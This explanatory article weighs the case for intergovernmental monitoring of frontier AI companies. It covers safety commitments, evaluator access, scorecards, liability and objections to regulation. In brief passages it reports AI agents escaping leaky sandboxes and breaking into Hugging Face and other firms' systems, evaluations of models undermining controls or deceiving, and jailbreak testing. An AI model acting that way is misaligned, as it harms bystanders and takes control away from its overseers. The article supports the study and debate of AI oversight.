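# Is intergovernmental monitoring of AI companies needed? The arguments for and against international oversight of AI development

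## What would it mean for governments to monitor AI companies together?

Under intergovernmental monitoring, states would jointly check whether companies building frontier AI keep their safety promises and obey the rules that apply to them. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A model at the frontier this year will probably be ordinary in two years, so the list of companies to monitor would also change over time.

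The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, found in its preliminary report that AI developers largely design the safety evaluations of their own products. The law requires some disclosures, but government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share, so assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Some developers have begun to restrict models that exceed a level of risk they set themselves, without a common standard or an outside check.

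### Commitment, compliance, monitoring, verification, enforcement

People in this debate often use these five words interchangeably, which causes a lot of confusion. An example with an invented company helps distinguish them.

Suppose Acme, a company that builds frontier models, announces that before releasing any new model it will test whether the model could help an amateur break into the control systems of a power station. The announcement is a *commitment*, a safety promise that a company makes publicly and that no law compels it to keep. If Acme runs the test, it is in *compliance*, meaning that it does what a commitment, a law or a treaty requires.

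*Monitoring* means continually collecting information on whether commitments and rules are kept. At each release Acme reports that it ran the test, and an office reads the reports and notices when one is missing. At this stage the office knows only what Acme has told it. *Verification* means testing the claim against evidence that does not depend on Acme's word. An outside laboratory gets access to the model, repeats the test and compares the results. *Enforcement* means imposing consequences for a breach. A regulator establishes that Acme released a model untested and fines it. Acme's country must first have made the promise a legal duty, since a regulator cannot ordinarily fine a company for breaking a voluntary commitment.

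*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) groups audits, evaluations, certificates and licences under one heading, "monitor compliance", which covers both filing Acme's reports and repeating its test. It helps to separate the two, because reporting is much easier to agree on. Companies already write reports, whereas repeating a test means letting outsiders work with an unreleased product. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* states explicitly that self-reporting does not remove the need for outside checks.

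Verification is also harder than the Acme story makes it look. Even if the laboratory repeats the test and the model passes, the laboratory still does not know whether Acme released that same model or secretly trained another one. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish between verifying declared and undeclared activity. For activity a company or state has declared, inspectors need to confirm that its models were developed as claimed and that the test results hold. For undeclared activity, they need to account for the use of every known data centre and satisfy themselves that there are no hidden ones. Acme might also refuse to let the laboratory in. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could presume a refusal conceals a violation, or that the rules could make refusal a breach in its own right.

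Even a perfect check of this kind would not show that the model is safe, because Acme may comply fully with a badly designed test. An inspector can confirm that a model scores below a certain threshold, but someone still has to work out whether that threshold has anything to do with the danger. Baker and colleagues treat this as an open problem outside their scope.

The body that finds a breach does not have to be the one that punishes it. Advocates of AI inspection most often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, points out that the agency inspects and reports but leaves the consequences to the UN Security Council and individual states.

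### Four levels of oversight

At the lowest level, Acme checks itself. Its staff run the test, its managers read the result, and the company decides what to publish. Acme may bring in an outside evaluator, but it chooses the evaluator and sets the terms of access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls such arrangements industry self-regulation, which no law requires and which companies accept because of pressure from customers or investors, or concern for their reputation.

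One level up, a national regulator checks Acme. A regulator is a public authority with legal power over companies in its territory or market, and it can demand documents and impose penalties. The European Commission also fits here because it enforces the European Union's AI Act much as a national authority would. A regulator differs from an AI security institute (called a safety institute in some countries), which is a state body that tests advanced models but usually has no power to forbid their release. Britain's institute has run its evaluations on a voluntary basis, so Acme could decline to take part.

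An international body might check the regulator's work. Without needing to visit Acme, its officials would ask Acme's government whether the law requires the test, whether the regulator employs people able to judge the results, and what the regulator did the last time a company skipped it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a 2023 proposal along these lines, in which an International AI Organisation would certify that states meet international oversight standards and help them build the capacity to regulate at home. If the states themselves do the examining, this is a peer review of states. Ho and colleagues name the international bodies for civil aviation and for fighting money laundering among the precedents.

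In the most intrusive option, an international body would send its own inspectors to Acme's data centre to go through the records and repeat the test. A scheme that the UN Scientific Advisory Board outlines shows how close this can be to ordinary national supervision. Developers would notify "their host government or a designated international body" before training a highly capable model, and the firms that rent out computing power would confirm that notice before letting the training begin. The scheme is national regulation with an added notification requirement if Acme notifies its own government, but if it notifies an international body, an American or Chinese company is answering directly to an authority that other states help to run.

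*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that inspectors' needs also differ between the national and international levels. A national regulator can rely on courts and police when dealing with a company that may hide things. An international inspectorate has neither, and a government may be helping the company hide them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) addresses this case and assumes that the people trying to defeat the checks work for a well-resourced state.

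For legal reasons, most talk of "monitoring companies" amounts to checking regulators. An intergovernmental body has states as its members and acts under a mandate they have agreed. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) contrasts such bodies with non-governmental organisations, which are not created by treaty and are subject to national law. Most treaties also bind states. InforMEA, a UN portal for environmental agreements, defines compliance as the "contracting parties" fulfilling their obligations, and a company such as Acme is not a contracting party. If a treaty requires frontier models to pass a test before release, Acme's government has a duty to make Acme run the test. If Acme doesn't run it, its government has to explain the failure to the other members.

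The usual vocabulary blurs the distinction between monitoring companies and monitoring governments. Wasil, in a single sentence, credits the nuclear agency with ensuring that companies do not violate international agreements and with inspecting to ensure that nations comply with theirs. International inspectors can inspect a private company directly, but only if its government has agreed by treaty to admit them, and normally a national law must also require the company to let them in.

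### Who would be watched

An inspectorate for frontier AI would have far fewer companies to monitor than a bank supervisor has banks. In October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that the Commission had sent questions about safety to around ten firms with the most advanced models, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and companies from China. Ten is one regulator's working figure and will change, but it gives the order of magnitude.

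They are also concentrated in the United States and China. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, US institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private firms produced 91% of these models. That year, the United States held 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters (groups of linked chips), and China held 15%.

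Press accounts have tended to overstate what this last figure measures. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns* (2026) describes it as the share of the computing power "that trains the most capable systems" and writes that the United States "controls" its part. The panel's count is based on where clusters are located. It covers both public and private machines, whatever they are running, and a cluster in the United States may well serve a customer elsewhere. The count includes only "known" clusters, so it would miss a secret data centre, which is what an inspector would most want to find. The figure is still good enough as a rough picture of where inspectors would have to go.

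Many proposals to monitor AI companies would do so by tracking chips and the data centres that house them, because training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computation. This amount, called training compute, is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The Scientific Advisory Board estimates that the computing resources used for frontier training have doubled roughly every six months over the past decade. Chips are easier to monitor than algorithms and data, which are easy to copy and hide. Outsiders can count the tens of thousands of chips in a building with its own power supply, measure the electricity they draw and, if necessary, cut off the supply of new ones. A single company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

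A developer can rent computing capacity abroad, which the Scientific Advisory Board lists among the ways around any check that depends on where the hardware is. Acme might have its headquarters in one country, train its model in a second and sell it in a hundred others, and each of these countries would have some interest in whether the test took place.

Very few of those hundred could find out for themselves. The panel judges that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models, and that most UN member states depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit. Because frontier AI is so concentrated, two governments could supervise nearly all of it without any new organisation, if they chose to. Every other country has to rely on them to do so, and if either stayed out of an international body, that body would miss a large part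 of the development it was meant to monitor.

### Three questions in one

The public debate about an international watchdog for AI companies involves at least three questions, though people tend to treat it as a single choice for or against. Does anyone outside the companies need to supervise them? If so, must the supervision be international? And could international supervision do what its supporters want?

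Some people agree that AI companies need outside supervision but disagree about whether it has to be international. On 13 October 2026 around 400 scientists called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and to keep a register of serious incidents, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. They argued that voluntary commitments by industry are not enough. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known signatories, also co-chairs the UN panel and co-wrote the paper by Ho and colleagues, so the call, the panel and the paper are not independent of each other. Virkkunen, who also supports outside supervision, had said a few days earlier that the EU's AI Act is sufficient to deal with the risks from rogue AI systems.

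The same report mentions Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who did not sign and who attributes the recent security incidents mainly to engineering failures, not to any existential risk from AI. This is a claim about how large the danger is, though people often take it as an argument against oversight. Someone could agree with LeCun and still want a regulator, since aircraft inspectors also work to prevent engineering failures.

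*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* grants that international cooperation may be unnecessary if the United States keeps its lead in AI through strong export controls on chips and very strong protection against the theft of its models. The federal government could then control frontier development through domestic regulation, at least in the short term. Ho and colleagues lean towards international cooperation because AI products and accidents both cross borders, so national rules may fail to protect even the country that makes them.

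The third question is partly technical, and experts disagree widely on that part. The Scientific Advisory Board reports that estimates for developing checks built into chips and good enough for use between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". The question is also partly political. Ho and colleagues think that monitoring may eventually be needed, but they expect it to be very difficult to set up across major geopolitical divides. It is consistent to believe both that only an international body would be adequate and that no such body is likely to work.

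Politicians have also begun to treat these matters separately. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the President of Finland and 21 other leaders, asks companies for independent evaluation and governments for common standards and shared incident reports. Only its last point asks UN member states to explore an international institution able to "enable verification". A government could act on the first two requests without pursuing the third.

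The separation also affects what counts as evidence for international monitoring. If Acme, an American company, breaks its promise to test a model, that is a reason to doubt that companies can supervise themselves. It does not show that the supervisor has to be international, because an American regulator with the right powers could have caught the breach. Showing that would require a case the American regulator could not reach or did not want to pursue, such as a model trained in a rented data centre abroad, or a test that the US government preferred Acme to skip because a Chinese competitor was about to release first.

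## What have AI companies promised, who checks, and have they kept their word?

The case for letting AI companies supervise themselves depends on whether they keep their promises without being forced to. If they do, an inspectorate would add little. But their record is hard to judge, because much of what they have promised is to write documents. Anyone can check whether a document exists, but finding out whether the company's engineers follow it is much harder.

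### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more have signed since. Each agreed to publish a policy on how it would test its models for severe risks and manage the risks it found. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tracks the published policies. Its latest count, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), lists policies from twelve companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI.

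METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, shows that six of the other eight signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices without writing a policy on severe risks, and Samsung had published a policy that covers only AI running on its devices. So about a year and a half after Seoul, 60% of the signatories had kept the easiest of their promises, although the four late signatories had less time.

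Most of the policies use thresholds. The company describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, tests for it, and states in advance what it will do if a model has it. OpenAI's policy has two levels, "High" and "Critical". If a model reaches "High" in an area such as cybersecurity, OpenAI promises to sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before releasing it. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

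The policies vary widely in how tightly they bind the companies. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting development in eight. Only seven companies committed to tests designed to bring out everything a model can do, and a weak test will make almost any model look safe. All twelve policies included some form of internal or external oversight and explained how the company could change the policy later.

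The Seoul signatories did not appoint anyone to check whether they follow the policies they publish, so nonprofits have begun counting the policies, though METR warns that listing a policy does not mean endorsing it. In a statement on the Paris AI summit, Anthropic, one of the signatories, welcomed the companies' commitments but said governments need to enforce the transparency of these plans. California has since passed a law requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

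### The Hiroshima code and the OECD questionnaire

The closest thing to intergovernmental monitoring of AI companies today is a questionnaire that companies answer through the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy states. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, drew up a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of its Hiroshima AI Process. The questionnaire, called a reporting framework, followed in February 2025.

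The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes how the voluntary OECD reporting framework works. Companies that choose to take part fill in a long questionnaire covering seven areas of safety and governance, including risk assessment, security, transparency and incident handling. The OECD publishes every submission in full on a public website, so analysts can compare the answers, as Perset and Fialho Esposito did in an OECD report of September 2025.

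This process monitors companies without verifying their answers, so it would not expose a company that reported a test it had skipped. The monitoring is also fairly light, because companies can decline to answer questions they find uncomfortable.

Several companies have declined to make submissions. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, looked at nine leading developers and found substantive submissions from three: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta, xAI and Mistral had submitted nothing, although all three are based in G7 countries. DeepSeek, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and Alibaba Cloud had also submitted nothing, but they are based in China, which is not in the G7.

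The three companies that answered also have the institute's three highest grades. Companies with the most presentable answers tend to be the ones that complete a voluntary questionnaire, so readers learn least about the companies that worry people most. Still, the institute calls the framework the first globally standardised way for developers to disclose their safety practices in comparable detail. Publishing answers under a company's name also puts some pressure on it to be truthful, because journalists and former employees can contradict a specific false claim.

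### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord is voluntary, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and Trump called the approach corporate "self-policing".

Each company agreed to four layers of control:

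- It will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, and make sure that they do not break into other computer systems.
- An internal team will check that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An external auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls independently.
- A committee of independent board members will receive the reports of both.

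Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single method of testing. They will meet regularly to work out standards among themselves. Auditors normally measure a company against an existing standard, but here the companies will write the standard while they hire the auditors. The text of the accord, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), does allow that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

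The accord had no timetable at first, but administration officials and the companies agreed on some dates when they met on 3 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance by then. As of early December 2026, none of these deadlines has passed, so it is too early to say whether the signatories have kept this promise.

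### Evaluators inside the companies

In the same month Anthropic made a more demanding promise, to let independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee, and on 12 September Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, pledged that his company would do the same. Employee-like access lets evaluators look at how the company trained a model, read the records of earlier tests and ask the staff what went wrong, whereas evaluators who receive only the finished model can only test how it behaves.

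Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that a team from METR had begun work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Under the terms CNA describes, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing the redacted content.

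SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing only one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, has run a joint business group with Anthropic since the two announced a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Under Anthropic's own criteria for independence, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially, which is hard to reconcile with paying Accenture directly for the work.

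OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations, which it announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms vary a good deal:

- Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them.
- Transluce has six weeks to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect behaviours such as deception, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out.
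- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Several critics quickly pointed out that this is not what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and is glad that the work is happening at all, but concludes that it falls short of employee-level access. He also notices that OpenAI presented the assessments as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the September pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

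The restrictions on talking to staff seem the most serious. OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo's team may speak to. If any other employee approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report. So an employee who knows of a skipped test couldn't report it to the assessors without the company's knowledge. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo does have the right to tell the public that it refused. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

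By early December, Anthropic has come close to its promise with one evaluator, and OpenAI has not yet met its own. Both companies choose who evaluates them, and either could end the practice without breaking a law. Earlier cooperation suggests that such evaluations can still be useful. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. METR was able to state that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, the companies had redacted no information important to its conclusions.

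### What the scorecards measure

Several groups have tried to grade the companies. The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six domains. They also sent the companies a survey, which five returned. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

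| Company | Overall grade (score) | Signed at Seoul | Published the promised policy | Answered the OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | Yes | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | No | – | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | Yes | Yes | No |
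| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | No | – | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Yes | No | No |

Keeping the Seoul promise does not guarantee a good grade. xAI published its policy and still got an F. Alibaba Cloud, which never signed, ranked higher, though the institute says its rating largely reflects Chinese regulation rather than the company's own leadership on safety.

These grades are based on public documents, so they measure what companies disclose rather than how they behave, though news reports often treat them as a verdict on conduct. The institute says it cannot independently verify what companies tell it and "must assume official reports are truthful". Its entry on the Seoul commitments goes further than most and records whether each company has put its policy into practice. Anthropic's entry reads "substantially implemented", based on Anthropic's own answer to the survey.

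The index also doesn't really test whether companies kept their promises. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, though none of the nine had promised to endorse it. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. The experts could weigh the indicators within a domain as they saw fit, and their individual grades are confidential, so an outsider can't work out exactly why Meta got a D+. One domain is graded partly on evidence from outside the companies, the models' results on standard safety tests. Those results help measure the products' safety but provide little evidence of whether a company followed its procedures.

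The survey still brought out some facts that companies did not have to disclose. OpenAI answered that it had no policy requiring it to notify any external body of a serious incident, which a company would be unlikely to announce unprompted.

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) looks more narrowly at the published policies of twelve companies. A company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would score 54%, three times the current median of about 18%. These scores, again, rate only the documents. More troublingly, the paper finds that the commitments are often too vague for readers to determine whether a company has kept them. If a company promises "appropriate safeguards" against misuse, for example, even an inspector with full access to its offices could have no basis for declaring a breach. Somebody would have to rewrite many of these promises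 before any verification, national or international, could begin.

Some evidence about companies' conduct doesn't depend on their own paperwork. Britain's AI Security Institute tries to "jailbreak" new models, which means tricking them into ignoring their safeguards. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, told a panel in February 2026 that the institute's testers could find a universal jailbreak within minutes at the beginning of 2025, but needed seven to ten hours for the latest models (Digital Watch, *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*, 2026). Because the testers attacked the models directly, this is good evidence that at least some companies have strengthened their safeguards. Clare added that the use of safeguards remains quite inconsistent across the industry, especially among companies behind the frontier.

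### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Version 2.2 (May 2025) was one of the eight policies in which METR found conditions for halting development. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0 and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

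The argument for such a condition is that if one company stops alone, its competitors will carry on developing the technology and the most cautious developer will lose its place at the frontier. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, some citing competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said that they endorse the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time, on the same verifiable terms.

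The institute's reviewers are more critical of this change. They call it a "moving goalpost" and say that it has "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute recommends that Anthropic restore the pledge. Their criticism is persuasive, because a promise to stop is easy to keep while the models are harmless. It begins to matter when they become dangerous and competition is fierce, so a company that withdraws the promise at that point has kept it only while it was easy to keep.

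Still, Anthropic changed its policy in public, and the policy, like the other eleven, included a procedure for changing it, so it is not quite accurate to say that the company broke its promise. METR's *Published company policies* lists four further revisions, up to version 3.4. An inspector checking compliance in March 2026 would have compared Anthropic's conduct with version 3.0 and might well have found nothing wrong. Verification can catch a company that secretly breaks its rules, but it cannot stop a company from openly rewriting them. To prevent that, someone else, such as a legislature or the parties to a treaty, has to control the rules.

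If the companies will pause only when their rivals verifiably do the same, someone has to verify the pauses, in China as well as in California. None of the companies is likely to accept a competitor in that role.

### What remains out of sight

Outsiders can tell from what companies publish that Mistral has released no policy or that Anthropic has rewritten its own, but not whether a company ran every test its policy requires or whether its managers overruled a worrying result. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the company's internal safety group, which they could have used without the public knowing.

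Both sides tend to fill this gap with what they already believe. Defenders of self-regulation note that there are few proven breaches, but if nobody checks, few would be proven whether companies were honest or not. Critics often treat secrecy as a sign of guilt, although a company may have good reasons to keep the details of a security test private. The record also cannot show that checking would have improved companies' behaviour, since no frontier company has yet worked under full verification.

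Much of what the public knows about AI companies' conduct comes from accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has since sued the company, alleging that this was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested that claim yet. Three outside researchers investigated the break-in, with six days on site in total. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than human researchers'.

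The White House accord may improve on this a little. After 31 December 2026, anyone should be able to ask whether each of the six companies has hired an auditor. The auditor will report its findings to a committee of the company's own board.

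## Why do some hold that supervision is unnecessary?

Meta and Nvidia signed the White House accord, but their chief executives see little need for anything stronger. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that companies and countries coordinate a slowdown in AI development. Within days, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, rejected the idea.

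Zuckerberg wrote that labs have the "responsibility and incentive" to move only as fast as they can train safely (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). Huang told a conference in San Francisco that "the market forces are already there" and that the industry needs no new laws or regulations (Business Today, *If you’re not confident... don’t release it*). He later told CBS News that development should go "as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else", but that companies should never ship unsafe products (Yeni Şafak, *Nvidia CEO urges AI development 'as fast as we can'*).

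Both men were answering a proposal to slow down, not a proposal to inspect, and a company can undergo inspection without slowing down. Still, if their reasons are sound, inspectors would have little to do. Together with two arguments from others, those reasons make a serious case against supervision: AI fails in ordinary ways that engineers can fix, companies lose money if they don't fix these failures, any rule would soon be out of date, and companies have shown that they will stop when they need to.

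### Faults that engineers can fix

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and now runs the company AMI Labs, has "zero concerns" about the security incidents of 2026. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did "exactly what they've been asked to do". He said the sandboxes (sealed environments for running software that might cause harm) that should have held them were "leaky and horribly designed". He calls such incidents "totally preventable".

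Concluding from this that supervision is unnecessary means accepting that engineers know how to build better sandboxes, that developers will build them after a failure exposes a weakness, and that the early failures will be small enough to learn from. LeCun defends the last point by arguing that AI improves gradually and in many fields at once, so no system will suddenly acquire overwhelming powers. He made this argument in Seoul on 12 October, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

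Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the most developed version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and think people can keep control of it without drastic policy interventions. They still support some supervision, including transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and mainly object to policies that would restrict who may build powerful models.

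LeCun may well be right about what went wrong at Hugging Face, but the assumption that developers fix such faults once they have seen them is weak. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a test, and an OpenAI agent got past another barrier two months after the Hugging Face attack. LeCun himself says that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity, which weakens the case for letting them check their own sandboxes.

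Huang's comparison with aircraft doesn't support his case either. In Seoul he said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, and he has also likened AI safety to airline safety, according to Whiteside in *How Jensen Huang sees AI safety, innovation*. But a public authority has to certify a new airliner's design before the manufacturer can sell it, so the manufacturer's own assurance of safety is not enough.

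This reply does not answer a different objection from LeCun. He worries more that large technology companies will shape the rules to protect themselves from new competitors, according to El Destape's *Está delirando*. This is a good reason to keep the largest companies from writing the rules and to exempt small developers from most of them. It is a weaker reason not to inspect the ten or so companies at the frontier, because they are the incumbents.

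### Companies that pay for their failures

Zuckerberg's argument rests mostly on incentives. In a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*, he argues that companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm, and that "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them". He concludes that any lab that neglects alignment, which means making a model act as people intend, will fall behind.

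Economists have long taken the liability half of this argument seriously. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the law-and-economics scholar Steven Shavell explains that liability works well when companies know more about their risks than a regulator does, as frontier AI companies do. Nobody has to specify the right safety test in advance, because a company that expects to pay for damage looks for the cheapest way to prevent it.

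Shavell also explains when this fails. A company's expected bill for an accident is roughly

*p* × *q* × min(*H*, *W*)

where *p* is the chance of the accident, *q* is the chance that the victims can make the company pay, *H* is the damage and *W* is everything the company owns. Liability gives the right incentive only if this bill is close to the expected damage, *p* × *H*.

Suppose Acme, the invented company from earlier, is worth $50 billion and could prevent an accident by spending $1 billion on tests and security:

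| Type of accident | Chance | Damage | Victims recover | Expected damage | Acme's expected bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within Acme's means | 5% | $40bn | Everything | $2bn | $2bn |
| Larger than Acme | 1% | $500bn | $50bn | $5bn | $0.5bn |
| Hard to trace | 5% | $40bn | Everything, in one case out of four | $2bn | $0.5bn |
| Mostly abroad | 5% | $40bn | $10bn | $2bn | $0.5bn |

Prevention is worth the money in every row, but Acme has a financial reason to pay for it only in the first. Bankruptcy caps Acme's loss at what it owns, so any damage beyond that costs it nothing extra. Harm involving AI will often be difficult to trace. For example, a hospital that loses its records to hackers may never learn which model they used. Victims in another country may have to win their case in the courts of Acme's country, or persuade those courts to honour a foreign judgment.

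Better liability law could close some of these gaps. If victims can prove their case only one time in four, courts could award four times the damage whenever they do. In the example, that would be $160 billion, which Acme doesn't have. A legislature could also require insurance, and an insurer with its own money at stake might inspect Acme more closely than a regulator would. But insurers limit what they will pay, and they have no long record of AI disasters to base premiums on. Private insurers would not cover the worst nuclear accidents in full, so in 1957 the US Congress capped the liability of reactor operators and promised public money above the insured amount.

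Customers are an even less reliable check, because they mostly care about harm to themselves. A criminal who wants to break into a power station prefers an agent that obeys him, and the power station isn't the AI company's customer. Hugging Face was likewise a bystander in OpenAI's test. Users do react when they are at risk themselves. Some businesses restrict what Muse, Meta's AI agent, can access because of security concerns, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026). Even so, more than 10 million people had set up accounts within a month and a half.

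Meta's experience is a useful test of what liability can do. In August 2026 it agreed to settle litigation unrelated to AI for about $18 billion, according to Xataka's *Jensen Huang, CEO de Nvidia*. Investors noticed the mounting legal costs, and Meta's shares fell after its next results. But the settlement equals less than four weeks of Meta's revenue, which was $64.6 billion in the third quarter. Even a penalty that large comes after the damage, which is tolerable only if money can repair the damage.

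### Rules that go out of date

In *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), the technology writer Larry Downes argues that technology changes exponentially while the law changes in small steps. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should therefore be free to build new things by default, with most problems dealt with as they appear. On this view, an AI inspectorate would spend its time checking compliance with rules that no longer addressed the danger.

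Rules based on training compute can quickly become outdated. At the doubling rate that the UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates, frontier training compute grows sixteenfold in two years. A threshold that only the largest training run crosses today would by then cover models trained with a sixteenth of the frontier's compute, while better algorithms might allow some dangerous models to be trained with too little compute to reach it. Anthropic's four revisions since February suggest that even companies struggle to keep their own rules current.

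By contrast, a duty to report serious incidents doesn't become obsolete when models improve. Nor does the duty in California's law to publish a safety framework and comply with it, because the framework can change while the duty stays the same. Rapid change is a strong reason not to write technical numbers into law, and a stronger reason not to write them into a treaty, since many governments would have to agree to each update. It is a poor reason to oppose monitoring, because a government would use monitoring to learn that its numbers were out of date.

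António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, starts from the same premise but reaches the opposite conclusion. At an AI safety summit in Barbados in November, he said the ability to govern the technology must evolve "just as quickly as the technology itself", according to The Brussels Times. He did not explain how the UN, with nearly 200 member states, would keep up.

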